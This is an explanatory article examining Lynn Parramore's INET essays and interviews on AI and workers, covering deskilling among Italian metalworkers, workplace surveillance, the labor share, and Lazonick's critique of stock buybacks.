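# Lynn Parramore's criticism of what the technology industry says about AI and work

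## Who is Lynn Parramore, and how have the articles on AI been received?

Lynn Parramore is a cultural historian who writes about the American economy for general readers. Parramore is a senior research analyst at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research institute in New York, and since 2023 has published interviews and essays there on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects workers. In them, Parramore disputes two claims that are common in the technology industry. The abundance claim is that AI will make goods and services so cheap and plentiful that nearly everyone gains. The inevitability claim is that AI's effects on work follow from the technology itself, so society can only adapt. Parramore argues instead that the gains go to whoever has power in the workplace and the boardroom, and that laws, unions and corporate governance rules can shift that power.

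Parramore came to economics late. According to a biography at the World Economic Forum, Parramore took a doctorate at New York University in 2007 and taught writing and semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings, there. Parramore's first book, *Reading the Sphinx*, was a work of cultural history. Parramore also worked in web publishing, as founding editor of the travel site IgoUgo and co-founder of Recessionwire. From 2009 to 2011 Parramore was a media fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a liberal think tank, and then became a contributing editor at the left-wing news site AlterNet. During those years Parramore co-edited a book on Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against inequality and the banks, and wrote an ebook, *Corporations for the 99%*, with the economist William Lazonick, whose work underlies much of Parramore's later writing on AI.

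The biography on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's (INET) *Lynn Parramore* page describes Parramore's work as a study of how "collective narratives and moral assumptions" shape economic life. AI is one of several subjects Parramore covers, and in the autumn of 2026 the others included Social Security cuts and Wall Street's effect on burger chains. Parramore was interested in corporate finance before ChatGPT, and in 2021 gave interviews about hedge funds that push companies into stock buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares so that profits are divided among fewer shares. People Managing People, a site for human-resources managers, lists a second INET title for Parramore, director of special projects.

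The purpose of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) explains some of what the articles take for granted. The financier George Soros and others founded it in 2009 to fund economic research outside the profession's standard models, after most mainstream economists had failed to foresee the financial crisis. For example, according to an August 2025 article listed on INET's *Labor* page, salaries do not adjust constantly to skills or technology but "follow the economy and politics". Anyone who holds this view will doubt that a forecast of what AI can do is also a forecast of its effect on pay.

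### The articles

These are Parramore's main articles on AI, in order:

- August 28, 2023: *Labor Economist: AI May Bring a Boom in Horrible Jobs*, an interview with Nadia Garbellini, an economist at the University of Modena, who warns that AI may make many jobs worse.
- September 11, 2023: *How Shareholder Value Fixation Turns AI and Robotics into a Recipe for Failure*, an interview with Lazonick, who blames a doctrine of corporate management for what new technology does to employees.
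- April 21, 2026: *What Does it Mean to Work Under Algorithmic Eyes?*, an essay on software that monitors and scores employees.
- August 10, 2026: *The AI Boom Runs on an Even More Dangerous Machine (Part 1)*, a history, drawn largely from Lazonick, of how American companies came to put shareholders first.
- August 18, 2026: Part 2 of the same article, which sets the industry's promise of abundance against companies "built for extraction" and calls for reform.
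- September 30, 2026: *Everyone's Asking the Wrong Questions About AI and Education*, on whether children have the security to learn at all, which Parramore thinks more pressing than AI in the classroom.
- November 9, 2026: *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future*, on voters' disenchantment with Silicon Valley in the midterm elections.

The four pieces from April to September 2026 belong to an INET series, "AI and the Future of the American Worker", which also had an instalment on May 11. Parramore has also reported on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, and the burdens they place on people who live nearby.

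The articles are about employers and companies throughout. The two 2023 interviews, the surveillance essay and Part 1 don't discuss the worry that AI systems might escape human control. The surveillance essay comes closest, when Parramore complains that American labor law is still written as if a person made the decision, though "Increasingly, there's nobody human there." But the problem described there is a manager who hands a judgment to software and then clicks "approve", and the company could give that judgment back to a person whenever it liked.

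### Productivity and the labor share

Part 1 opens with a statistic that readers need two terms to follow. Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked; the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the unions, uses output per average hour. The labor share is the part of national income, or of a firm's output, that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 and earns 60. New software raises output to 120, and the employer raises pay to 66. Productivity is up 20% and pay is up 10%, but the labor share has fallen from 60% to 55% (66/120). The worker got 6 of the extra 20, and the company kept 14. Pay would have had to rise 20%, to 72, to keep the labor share at 60%.

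The worker is better off but has lost ground to the owners. An executive who says that AI raised this worker's pay and a critic who says that the owners took most of the gain are both right. Much of the dispute about AI and work consists of people answering one of these claims with the other.

The statistic in Part 1 is the labor share of the whole United States. Thomas Ferguson, INET's research director, was charting it with two colleagues, Servaas Storm and Jie Chen, when it was near its lowest level on record. Ferguson had expected the big falls to come in the 1980s or after 2002, when Chinese imports surged, and was surprised to find another in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. He suspected the cause was what Lazonick calls shareholder value ideology, the doctrine that a company exists to make its shareholders richer. As the example shows, a falling share does not show that pay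 fell, and AI cannot have caused the 1999 fall. Parramore uses the chart as evidence about the kind of company now buying AI.

### Who is speaking

Both of the 2023 articles are interviews. Parramore chooses the guest, writes the introduction and frames the questions, while the guest supplies most of the evidence. In the first Lazonick interview, for instance, the history of robots in Japanese and German factories comes from Lazonick, and its accuracy depends on Lazonick's research.

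Some of the central ideas, though, come from Parramore as interviewer. Parramore recalls living in the Czech Republic just after the Iron Curtain fell, when telephones were hard to find because the old regime had not wanted ordinary citizens to have them. Parramore's conclusion is one of the most concise rejections of the inevitability claim in the articles: "The regime, the dominant system, is the issue. Not the technology." Lazonick agrees and moves on to the Hollywood screenwriters' strike. Near the end, Parramore adds "Or a cudgel" to Lazonick's remark that AI can be a tool.

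The questions are friendly. Parramore asks whether Lazonick is concerned that AI will give businesses more ways to hold down wages ("Oh, yes"), but never presents Lazonick, a former co-author, with a contrary finding. The introduction is also bleaker than Lazonick's answers, which are the better guide to Lazonick's opinion. According to the introduction, new technology under the present corporate doctrine will serve greed rather than the people who do the work, "Or anyone else, for that matter." Lazonick is unsure how far AI differs from earlier machines, and thinks that it could yield many more new drugs if people who care about medicine control the research.

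By 2026 Parramore had moved to essays, which makes it harder to separate Parramore's views from Lazonick's. Part 1 has one extended quotation from Lazonick, and most of the rest is Parramore's retelling. Near the start, Parramore credits Lazonick with the warning that the AI boom will make the problem worse unless corporate governance is reformed. Part 1 ends, before the discussion continues in Part 2, with Parramore's own claim that AI is "getting plugged straight into a machine built to squeeze workers" and that this is already happening. The cases in Part 1, of which Boeing is the most detailed, predate the current boom. They are evidence about how large American companies have spent their profits, not about whether AI changes that pattern or reinforces it.

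The surveillance essay draws on a wider range of sources. Parramore quotes a business psychologist at the University of Bremen and researchers at the University of Western Ontario, and cites a think tank's study of 500 AI vendors. But Garbellini and Ferguson appear in this essay too, so when one of her articles seems to confirm another, both may be relying on the same person.

### Reprints and replies

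The articles have drawn little response. Mostly, sympathetic outlets have shared them, and only one reprint added an argument. Yves Smith, who edits the finance and economics blog Naked Capitalism, republished the first Lazonick interview there with an introductory note and credited the note's argument to a "tech maven" identified only as BC.

In the note, Smith makes a claim that Lazonick had not made, that AI has no inherent barriers to entry (obstacles that keep new firms out of a market) and no inherent economies of scale (costs per unit that fall as a firm grows). A small law firm could train a system to draft its routine letters and court filings without a giant company's permission or resources. On this view, the large technology companies have no ready way to extract rents (profits beyond what competition would allow). BC thinks this is the main reason for the frightening press coverage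 of AI, since the same companies are pushing for laws that would limit who may use it.

Smith's readers immediately debated this claim. One, posting as Skip Intro, objected that systems like ChatGPT benefit from the quantity of text behind them, and that access to so much text is a substantial barrier. Another, posting as Random, answered that free models already existed, most of them descended from one that Facebook had released, and that anybody with $5,000 to $10,000 of hardware could adapt one to a particular job, though it would generally fall short of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Skip Intro was talking about building a model, which is expensive, while Random was talking about adapting one, which is cheap. The cheap models Random described existed because a very large company had paid for the first one. Smith's claim is therefore right about the law firm but much too broad for the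 industry.

It also does little to address Lazonick's worry. In Smith's example, the firm still needs less human work than before, as acknowledged in the note. Competition among AI suppliers would determine how much the firm pays for its software, but what happens to the clerk depends on the firm.

A third reader, Laura Creighton, made the most useful historical correction. Parramore's introduction presents the shareholder doctrine as simply a license for enrichment. Creighton pointed out that Michael Jensen, one of the economists behind it, was addressing a real problem in a 1976 paper with William Meckling, because salaried executives were enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense. Paying executives in stock was supposed to fix this, but by Creighton's account it made the problem worse by rewarding them for managing the share price. In Part 1, three years later, Parramore gives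 a little more of this background, mentioning the complaint that managers of the 1960s and 1970s had built sprawling empires with too little regard for shareholders' wealth.

The economics institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro printed the Garbellini interview in the English-language paper of its doctoral entrance examination, IE-UFRJ's *Seleção para o Doutorado 2023* (2023), next to a *Financial Times* article on the return of big government. Candidates had to explain, in Portuguese, four effects of AI on working conditions, the interviewee's opinion of technological unemployment, and how and when innovations like AI can benefit workers. Because this was a reading test, it shows that the examiners found the text suitable for future economists but is little evidence that they agreed with it. They correctly attributed the opinions to "the interviewee" in each part of the question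 and named Parramore only as the author of the text.

The articles have also drawn smaller responses. S. E. Anderson, an author and activist, sent the full surveillance essay to several mailing lists within a week of its publication, and one list's archive shows a single view and no replies. In *The hidden costs of AI*, Richard Eskow relayed Parramore's reporting that data centers push up electricity bills, inflation and interest rates for ordinary households while technology and utility executives profit. Eskow was already a friendly audience, having had Parramore as a guest on the program *The Zero Hour* in 2021.

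No economist outside this circle appears to have published a reply to any of the articles, and no AI company or executive seems to have answered them either. The lack of replies is weak evidence about whether the arguments are right, because economists seldom write rebuttals to magazine-style interviews, and one who disagreed with Lazonick about buybacks would more likely criticize Lazonick's own papers. The articles themselves have therefore had little public testing, and the sharpest objections to them so far came from a blog's comment section.

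## Does AI make work better for the people who do it?

Employers and software companies often promise that AI will take over the tedious parts of a job and leave people the interesting ones. In *Labor Economist*, the 2023 interview with Nadia Garbellini, Parramore quotes promises that AI is the "end of boring work" and that it is "empowering" employees to reach "maximum productivity". Garbellini's reply is mostly about the quality of jobs. She won't predict whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, partly because training AI systems takes a lot of human labor, but she fears that the new jobs will be badly paid, isolating and mindless.

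Garbellini bases this on interviews with Italian metalworkers, who complained of deskilling, a faster pace, weaker bargaining and constant tracking.

### What the metalworkers described

Deskilling is a change in a job that leaves the worker needing less knowledge and making fewer decisions. The previous generation of operators programmed their own numerical control machines (machine tools that follow coded instructions), looked out for small faults and stepped in when they saw fit. Now computer scientists and engineers write the programs, many of whom work for the machine's supplier. In some plants the operator doesn't even choose which program to run, because the matching program starts when an optical reader scans a barcode on the batch of parts, according to Gaddi, Garbellini and Garibaldo in *Industry 4.0 and Its Consequences for Work and Labour*.

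The pace rose because workers are needed mainly to start and unload a machine, and managers treat the minutes in between as idle time. They assign each worker more machines, so one person may run two, three or four and has to watch them all for jams. Workers said this tired them mentally even more than physically. Delivery dates add to the pressure. Brondino, Gaddi and Garbellini (2025), in *Technical progress, organisational innovations and labour intensity*, give the example of an order due in three days at a plant where four people work eight hours a day. The four workers have 96 hours of labor (3 × 4 × 8) to finish it, and if the job takes more, they have to speed up.

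A union can argue with a foreman about how long a task should take, but companies present computerized cycle times, the minutes allowed for each operation, as objective and not open to negotiation. Garbellini responds that people chose the parameters. But the union may be unable to negotiate with those people. For example, Magneti Marelli, an Italian parts maker, learns which parts to make and in what order only five days before Porsche assembles a car in Germany, and must rearrange shifts and workloads to match.

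The tracking needs no cameras. Each worker logs in at the start of a shift and each component carries a code, so the company can trace a faulty part to the stage where the fault occurred and the person who was there. Companies usually describe this as a way of tracing products, but Gaddi and colleagues argue that it can't be separated from tracking the workers, even where tracing products is the main purpose.

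### How far the interviews carry

The 2023 interview is unclear about where these findings come from. Garbellini first discusses a European Commission report on uses of AI in industry, then says "the report found" when she turns to the metalworkers, as if the Commission had interviewed them. Later she refers to "our interviews". The findings probably come from the report by Gaddi and colleagues, which has 25 case studies, mostly in northern Italy, including Ducati, Lamborghini and Bosch. The researchers questioned managers and workers, though not both at every site, and spoke to 19 workers at Ducati. Brondino and colleagues draw on a larger set of interviews, which they conducted with the metalworkers' union FIOM and which cover about 100 metalworking plants.

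Their method, the workers' inquiry, comes from a group of Italian Marxists of the early 1960s. Union delegates help set the questions, draw a rough map of their workplace and choose whom to interview. The researchers then write up the interviews and discuss them with the delegates until they agree on an interpretation. This is a good way to learn how a factory runs, since the delegates know where to look. But the interviews are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because the delegates did not choose people at random and one of the three authors works in FIOM's research office. The article lists the consequences of eight kinds of technology, but not the number of plants where each one appeared.

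Some support comes from outside the group. BARMETAL's *Country Factsheet*, from a European project on collective bargaining in the metal industry, reports that Italian workers tend to describe heavier workloads after digital tools are introduced. The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a counterexample on deskilling, an Italian car-parts supplier that replaced single-task stations with stations where one worker makes the whole product. A consultancy in lean production advised it on the change. Brondino and colleagues hold lean production, which aims to remove every wasted minute and movement, partly responsible for the faster pace elsewhere.

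The report by Gaddi and colleagues is also more positive than the interview with Parramore, and it includes findings that did not come up there. The group had seen no sign of layoffs, although companies were raising output without hiring. Many union representatives liked some of the new technology, and in some places robots had taken over the loading of heavy parts.

Most of the technology is not what people now call AI. "Industry 4.0" means connecting machines, plants and suppliers through shared software, and much of what the metalworkers described runs on barcodes and scheduling databases. The report's figures for Ducati are from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The complaints about pace and tracking probably apply to newer systems too, because they depend on who sets the targets and who sees the data. The complaint about deskilling is less certain to apply, and we can't settle the question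 from interviews about older technology. A machine operator who can describe a job to a coding model in plain Italian might be able to program the machine again, or the company might decide it no longer needs an operator.

### The dispute with David Autor

Parramore also asked Garbellini about David Autor, a labor economist at MIT who thinks AI could help rebuild the middle class. In a 2024 essay, Autor argued that earlier computers made expert professionals more valuable but took over routine office and factory work, which left fewer middle-skill jobs. AI could reverse this by guiding people with moderate training through decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other costly experts. His model is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who diagnoses and prescribes. Autor says this could happen, not that it will, and has since argued in *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) for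 designing AI that makes human skill more valuable.

Garbellini criticizes two studies that supporters of this view cite. The larger, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents got it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The 2023 version, which was the one available when Garbellini spoke, reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices.

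The other study was an experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half finished in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher, with the weaker writers gaining the most.

Garbellini objects that both samples come from technologically advanced services and don't represent the whole labor market. That is true, but it limits how widely the results apply and doesn't refute them. Noy and Zhang assigned ChatGPT at random, so their result is good evidence about the tasks they tested, even though it leaves out other workers. Answering customers' complaints is also not an elite occupation. The objection applies at least as strongly to Garbellini's own sample, which comes from one industry in one country and which a union helped to choose.

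Garbellini's finding that technology is splitting the workforce into a skilled group and an unskilled one is compatible with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. They compared people doing the same job, while she compares the machine operator with the engineer who now writes the operator's programs. The gap between two support agents can narrow while the gap between the agents and the people who build their software widens.

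Garbellini makes a stronger point when she asks who benefits from higher productivity. Brondino and colleagues point out that the usual measure, value added per hour, equals the hourly wage multiplied by one plus the ratio of profits to wages. If the wage is €20 and profits are half of wages, value added is €30 an hour. If the company then raises profits to three-quarters of wages by making people work harder, value added rises to €35 an hour, so measured productivity rises by 17% while the wage stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting issues resolved, which measures actual work done, but they still leave open who gets the money.

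The narrower gap between agents might hurt some of them. Suppose an expert resolves 3 issues an hour and a novice 2. If the assistant makes the novice 34% faster and does nothing for the expert, the novice reaches 2.68, and the expert's lead shrinks from 50% to 12%. An employer who was paying the expert 50% more now has a reason to stop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant works partly by spreading the best agents' methods to the others, so the experts may have helped train their own competitors. According to Garbellini, Autor worries most about the devaluation of expertise, which is close to what the metalworkers complained of.

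The findings on the support agents' experience of the job, though, are more positive than anything in Garbellini's interviews. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also found that more agents stayed in their jobs. The work seems to have become less unpleasant, whatever the company did with the savings.

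### Hiring, monitoring and pay

Novices gain from an AI assistant only if someone hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare employment across occupations with different exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and it appeared in employment rather than pay. This complicates the optimistic reading of the support-agent study, because the people an assistant helps most are the ones employers may stop hiring.

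According to Stanford University (2026), Brynjolfsson said at an event in March 2026 that employment is falling among workers who use AI to automate tasks but growing among those who use it to learn. This was presented to young people as career advice, but it is of limited use to someone whose employer decides what the software is used for.

Not all economists on labor's side are alarmed about AI. In notes for a May 2026 discussion, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) called its level of alarm "pretty low" and treated AI as one more technological shock. It blamed bad pay and conditions on American policies that were weak before AI and saw little reason why AI would make them worse. Parramore would agree that the policies are weak, but she thinks AI gives employers new ways to exploit them.

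Parramore's April 2026 essay on surveillance makes that argument, and it deals with working conditions more directly than the rest of the series. Parramore distinguishes software that tracks what employees do from software that makes decisions about them, and calls both "bossware". Parramore writes that many workers could accept a count of packages delivered or sales closed, but they object to having their idle minutes, bathroom breaks and tone of voice measured. Some employers also use programs that supposedly read emotions from faces or posture. These programs are more likely to misread women, older employees and people of color.

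The best evidence in the essay is an experiment in which people did the same task while monitored by either a human or an "AI Technology Feed". Even when the feedback was identical, those monitored by the AI felt more stressed, more powerless and less creative. The other examples are telling but anecdotal. Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees after detecting devices that fake mouse movements, and the monitoring company WorkComposer left more than 21 million screenshots of people's work exposed online. The essay is weaker where it relies on Garbellini. Parramore quotes her phrase "ever-decreasing degree of autonomy" as a warning of what AI could do to jobs, but in 2023 Garbellini was describing metalworkers whose machines someone else already programmed.

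Monitoring can make work worse even if each target looks reasonable. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024), an interview study of workers under surveillance, quotes an explanation of how this happens in warehouses, delivery and call centers. Employers compare each person's speed with the average and discipline the slow ones. Somebody is always below average unless everyone works at the same speed. The slower workers then cut corners on quality and safety to catch up, which raises the average and makes it harder to meet the next time.

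The evidence on pay is thinner. Parramore cites a Washington Center for Equitable Growth study of 500 AI vendors for its warning that employers may use such systems to pay people differently for much the same work, leaving workers unable to predict their income. A survey of vendors is good evidence of what employers can buy, but it can't show how many workers already have their pay set this way.

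Thomas Ferguson warns in the same essay that industry analysts privately advise employees to experiment with AI on their own time and not tell their employers what they learn. The advice makes sense for workers who expect the company to use that knowledge to replace them. But it also slows the spread of good ideas, so insecure jobs can make AI less useful to the companies that buy it. Ferguson expects AI to be easier to introduce in northern Europe, where workers have stronger protection.

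### Garbellini's remedies

Garbellini wants research to return to full public control. She argues that private companies pay for technology that lowers their costs, so they have little interest in machines that reduce fatigue or pollution but need more labor. The public already pays for some of the technology. Gaddi and colleagues calculate that under the Italian government's Industry 4.0 plan, a company investing €1 million in qualifying equipment got a tax benefit of €360,000 over five years, compared with €96,000 under the ordinary rules. The plan set no employment targets in return.

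She also wants union representatives to have stronger rights to information and decision-making power over companies' main strategic choices. This fits her evidence better, because a manager, not a laboratory, decided that one person should run four machines, and a union with a say in staffing could have objected. Information alone has not been enough. Italy's national metalworking agreement already entitles unions to hear about major changes in technology beforehand, but Gaddi (2021), in *Team-working and industrial relations in the metalworking industry*, found that companies often told them only after buying the machines, when the unions could bargain only over how people would work with them.

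## Is what AI does to workers inevitable?

Parramore and Lazonick argue that AI's effects on workers are not inevitable, because who gains from a technology depends on the rules and incentives of the companies that use it. Companies also choose how to introduce it. The Italian managers who bought machines before telling the union could have told the union first.

Lazonick told Parramore in 2023 that "a lot of routine work is going to be automated away" and that cheaper labor elsewhere will do the rest, but he disputes that this determines what happens to the people who did that work. His example is someone who writes press releases. If ChatGPT writes them, the company may need only a person to check the facts. The writer's future then depends on whether there is other work that AI can't do, such as digging for new information, and on whether anyone pays for retraining. Lazonick thinks American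 society is "not currently structured for that".

An essay from Harvard's Ash Center adds that calling a technology inevitable helps to sell it, because other people then start building for it. The industry therefore has a motive to make the claim, whether or not it is true.

### Telephones and robots

Parramore's example of communist Czechoslovakia keeping telephones from ordinary citizens is a weak comparison for AI at work, because employers are eagerly buying AI and the dispute is over how they use it. Lazonick's reply about screenwriters offers a closer comparison. Streaming increased demand for scripts, but production companies could still offer poor terms because someone else would always take the job.

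Lazonick's best example is robotics. Japan and then Germany led the world in both making and using industrial robots, and blue-collar workers in those countries had more secure jobs than workers in the United States or Britain. Because the Japanese and German workers weren't afraid of losing their jobs, they talked to engineers about problems on the shop floor and shared what they knew. In contrast, American employees who follow the advice Ferguson reported hide what they learn about AI. Lazonick also thinks low pay can slow adoption, since a business that can hire people at $12 an hour may not bother to buy a machine.

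If Lazonick is right, job security makes new technology easier to introduce. But he gives no figures in the interview, and Japan and Germany had other reasons to buy robots, including large car industries. Their example shows that secure factory jobs and heavy automation can exist together, but not that the security caused the automation.

### How American companies came to pay out their profits

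In Part 1, Parramore begins the history in 1951, when Frank Abrams, the chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey, wrote that managers should balance the claims of stockholders, employees, customers and the public. Lazonick (2026), in *Corporate Finance in the Theory of Innovative Enterprise*, calls the practice of those decades "retain-and-reinvest". Large companies paid out roughly half of their profits as dividends and put most of the rest into employees and new products. Lazonick acknowledges that this mainly benefited white men.

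Until 1982, a company that bought its own shares on the open market risked a charge of manipulating the price. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, adopted Rule 10b-18. The rule protects a company from that charge if, among other conditions, it buys no more in a day than 25% of the average daily trading over the previous four weeks. Under that limit, Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, could buy up to $8.9 billion of its own shares every day in December 2025. Companies don't have to disclose their daily purchases, and according to Lazonick the SEC has never investigated whether a company broke the limit.

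Parramore turns next to Michael Jensen, who joined Harvard Business School in 1985 and argued that managers were holding on to cash they should "disgorge" to shareholders. In 1990 Jensen and Kevin Murphy helped popularize paying executives in stock. By 2024 the 500 highest-paid chief executives, excluding a few extreme cases such as Elon Musk, received an average of $34.4 million, 83% of it from stock options and awards. The people who approve buybacks therefore gain personally when the share price rises.

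Executives also have reason to fear for their jobs. In 2013 the investor Carl Icahn bought 0.9% of Apple and demanded that the company buy back $150 billion of its shares. An investor with such a small stake can still threaten a company because pension and mutual funds have a duty to vote their shares, and an investor who wins them over can replace the board. Apple spent $45 billion on buybacks the next year, then a record for any company, in what Lazonick calls a protection racket.

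Parramore says Boeing spent about $43 billion on buybacks from 2013 to early 2019, while its 737 MAX was selling well. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The share price reached a record between the crashes, and Boeing was still buying back shares in the week before the second crash. Lazonick believes Boeing put its share price ahead of the people and systems needed to build safer planes. The buybacks prove that Boeing could have afforded more engineers, but not that it would otherwise have hired them or that they would have caught the fault.

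### What a buyback does

Suppose a company earns $100 a year and has 100 shares that trade at $20, so the market values it at $2,000. It spends $200 of spare cash buying back 10 shares. The same profit is now spread over 90 shares, so earnings per share rise from $1.00 to $1.11. But the company has $200 less cash and is now worth $1,800, which is still $20 a share, so the shareholders who didn't sell are no richer.

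An executive whose bonus depends on earnings reaching $1.10 a share now receives it, although the company has sold nothing more. The share price rises only if investors respond. If they keep paying 20 times earnings, the price goes to $22.22 and every executive who holds stock gains too. Investors might keep paying that multiple because they agree with Jensen that the managers would have wasted the money.

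If the company instead spends the $200 on training its workers to use AI, this year's $100 profit becomes a $100 loss (ignoring tax), because accountants treat training as an expense. The buyback left profit unchanged. In later years the training would have to add $11.11 to annual profit to raise earnings per share as much as the buyback did. Good training might easily beat that return, which is only 5.6%. But an executive whose bonus depends on this year's earnings per share will still prefer the buyback.

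### The figures in Part 1

Lazonick's figures cover 216 companies that were in the S&P 500 in January 2020 and had been on the stock market since 1981. These companies spent 4.4% of their net income (profit after all costs and taxes) on buybacks in 1981–83 and 62.2% in 2017–19. Parramore writes in Part 1 that Lazonick studied more than 2,000 companies that stayed in the index from 1981 to 2019, which is impossible because the index contains only about 500. Parramore has both percentages nearly right but dates the second to "the late 2000s", a decade too early.

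The table gives Lazonick's figures for the 216 companies, as percentages of net income.

| Period | Dividends | Buybacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–84 | 48.3 | 8.6 | 56.9 |
| 1985–89 | 50.3 | 29.5 | 79.8 |
| 1990–94 | 53.9 | 20.5 | 74.4 |
| 1995–99 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 77.7 |
| 2000–04 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 78.4 |
| 2005–09 | 40.7 | 54.8 | 95.5 |
| 2010–14 | 35.7 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| 2015–19 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 112.2 |

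Buybacks mostly came on top of dividends rather than replacing them. In the last period the companies paid out more than they earned, which a company can do by borrowing, using up its cash, selling assets or cutting staff.

The group includes only companies that survived for 39 years, which are older than most. It leaves out Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, which all joined the stock market after 1981, and so misses most of the companies behind the AI boom. Figures for a wider group are similar. Lazonick finds that 493 companies spent 56% of their net income on buybacks and 41% on dividends from 2014 to 2023. Parramore's errors are careless, but they don't affect the conclusion that payouts rose enormously.

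The interpretation is a bigger problem. Lazonick wrote in 2014 that these payments "left very little for investments in productive capabilities or higher incomes for employees". But net income is what remains after a company has paid for wages and research. Between 2016 and mid-2024, Apple spent an average of $69 billion a year on buybacks and $20 billion on research and development. Lazonick argues that Apple should have spent more on research or on its store staff, and it could have, but the size of the payout alone doesn't show that it spent too little.

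### Can shareholders put the money to better use?

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School quotes that 2014 passage in *Buybacks, Capital Flows, and Investment* (2019) and calls the idea of excessive payouts a "meme". Fried and Wang (2018) accept that payouts are large, at $7 trillion for S&P 500 companies from 2007 to 2016, or over 96% of net income. But they object that this total ignores the money companies raise by issuing new shares. A mature company with few good projects can pay its shareholders, who can then finance a younger company with better ones.

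Lazonick replies that a company can't "return" money to people who never gave it any. Apple has raised money from the public stock market only once, selling $97 million of shares in 1980. Icahn and Warren Buffett bought their Apple shares from other shareholders, so none of what they paid reached the company. This is a good objection to the word "return", but it doesn't address the argument about reinvestment, because Icahn could have put his $2 billion profit into a start-up. Lazonick himself describes how the stock market finances research in biotech, where young companies sell shares years before they have a drug to sell.

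He has a better reply in his theory of how companies innovate. Skilled teams learn together over years, and their knowledge is worth little once the company breaks them up. A shareholder can move cash from one company to another in a day but can't move the team. Workers also have reason to care who gets the cash. Nick Hanauer, a businessman who campaigned for a higher minimum wage, says the richest 10% of Americans own about 90% of shares. If shareholders reinvest the money well, it may create good jobs, but probably not for the people whose employer paid it out.

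Companies also defend buybacks as a way to offset the shares they give to employees. A company that gives an engineer $50,000 in new shares and buys back the same amount has, in effect, paid the engineer in cash, so critics of buybacks should not count that money as lost to workers. Lazonick answers that companies usually buy back far more shares than they issue to employees. He also thinks that if stock awards make people work better, the share price should rise and reward them without any help from the company.

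### Why labor's share fell

Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) notes that the labor share has fallen markedly since the 1980s, and Miller's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* cites an August 2026 report of a record low. There is little doubt about the decline, but economists disagree about its cause.

Buybacks can't lower the labor share directly, because a company pays for them out of profit, after it has paid its workers. In Lazonick's explanation, executives who gain from a higher share price have a reason to cut jobs and hold down wages so that there is more profit to distribute. He applies this to American car workers, who in his view suffered in the 1980s because companies wanted to escape unions and find cheaper labor in the South, not because of automation.

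This explanation only partly fits the 1999 drop that Ferguson, Storm and Chen noticed. According to Lazonick, buybacks by S&P 500 companies first exceeded dividends in 1997, shortly before the drop. But buybacks had already more than tripled as a share of profits in the late 1980s, and they fell slightly after 1999. The change took decades, so it doesn't easily explain a break in a single year.

At least three rival explanations could each be partly true. If machines take over tasks, more of the income from production goes to the machines' owners. If companies can import goods or move factories abroad, workers at home have less power to ask for a raise. The 1999 drop came too early to blame on China, but trade could still have caused some of the later decline.

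Under the third explanation, the growth of dominant firms, workers' share of what companies produce can fall even if no company treats its workers any worse. Imagine two companies of equal size, one that pays 70% of what it produces to its workers and one that pays 50%. Together they pay 60%. If the second grows to three times the size of the first, the combined share drops to 55%, though neither company has changed the share it pays. Many large technology companies are like the second one, with high profits and few workers for their size.

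If shareholder value ideology were the main cause, the labor share should have fallen less in countries and companies that resisted it. Neither Part 1 nor Lazonick's 2026 paper tests whether it did. The doctrine plausibly contributed to the drop in the labor share, but Parramore goes too far in calling the drop its "predictable result".

### The companies paying for the AI boom

AI companies are spending so much on data centers that they might have to stop buying back their own shares. In 2024, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the ten companies outside finance that bought back the most stock, a group that spent an average of 61% of net income on buybacks. But data-center spending has grown a great deal since then, so the 2024 figures don't show whether Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have cut buybacks to pay for it.

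Nvidia, by contrast, added $150 billion to its buyback program in September 2026, bringing the total to $235 billion. Common Dreams' *Tech Giant Nvidia Announces Largest Stock Buyback in US History* (2026) called it a record. The board has authorized that total, but the company can spend less. *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback* (Hoffman, 2026) describes the buyback as a bet by the chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia can fund much of the AI buildout and still reward its shareholders.

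INET responded with an article, *NVIDIA's $150-Billion Protection Payoff*, which applies Lazonick's argument about protection money to Huang and describes a system "starving productive investment". Nvidia is an awkward example of this, because Lazonick usually argues that the biggest buyers of their own shares are living off products from an earlier, more innovative period, and Nvidia's chips are at the center of the current boom. The case does support his point about distribution, since a company with $235 billion to spare could plainly afford to share more with its workers, its suppliers' workers or the public.

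Shareholder payouts do not seem to be shrinking across the whole economy. *Capitalism is eating itself* (Godfrey, 2026) reports that the world's 1,500 largest listed companies spent $2.18 trillion on dividends and buybacks in the first half of 2026.

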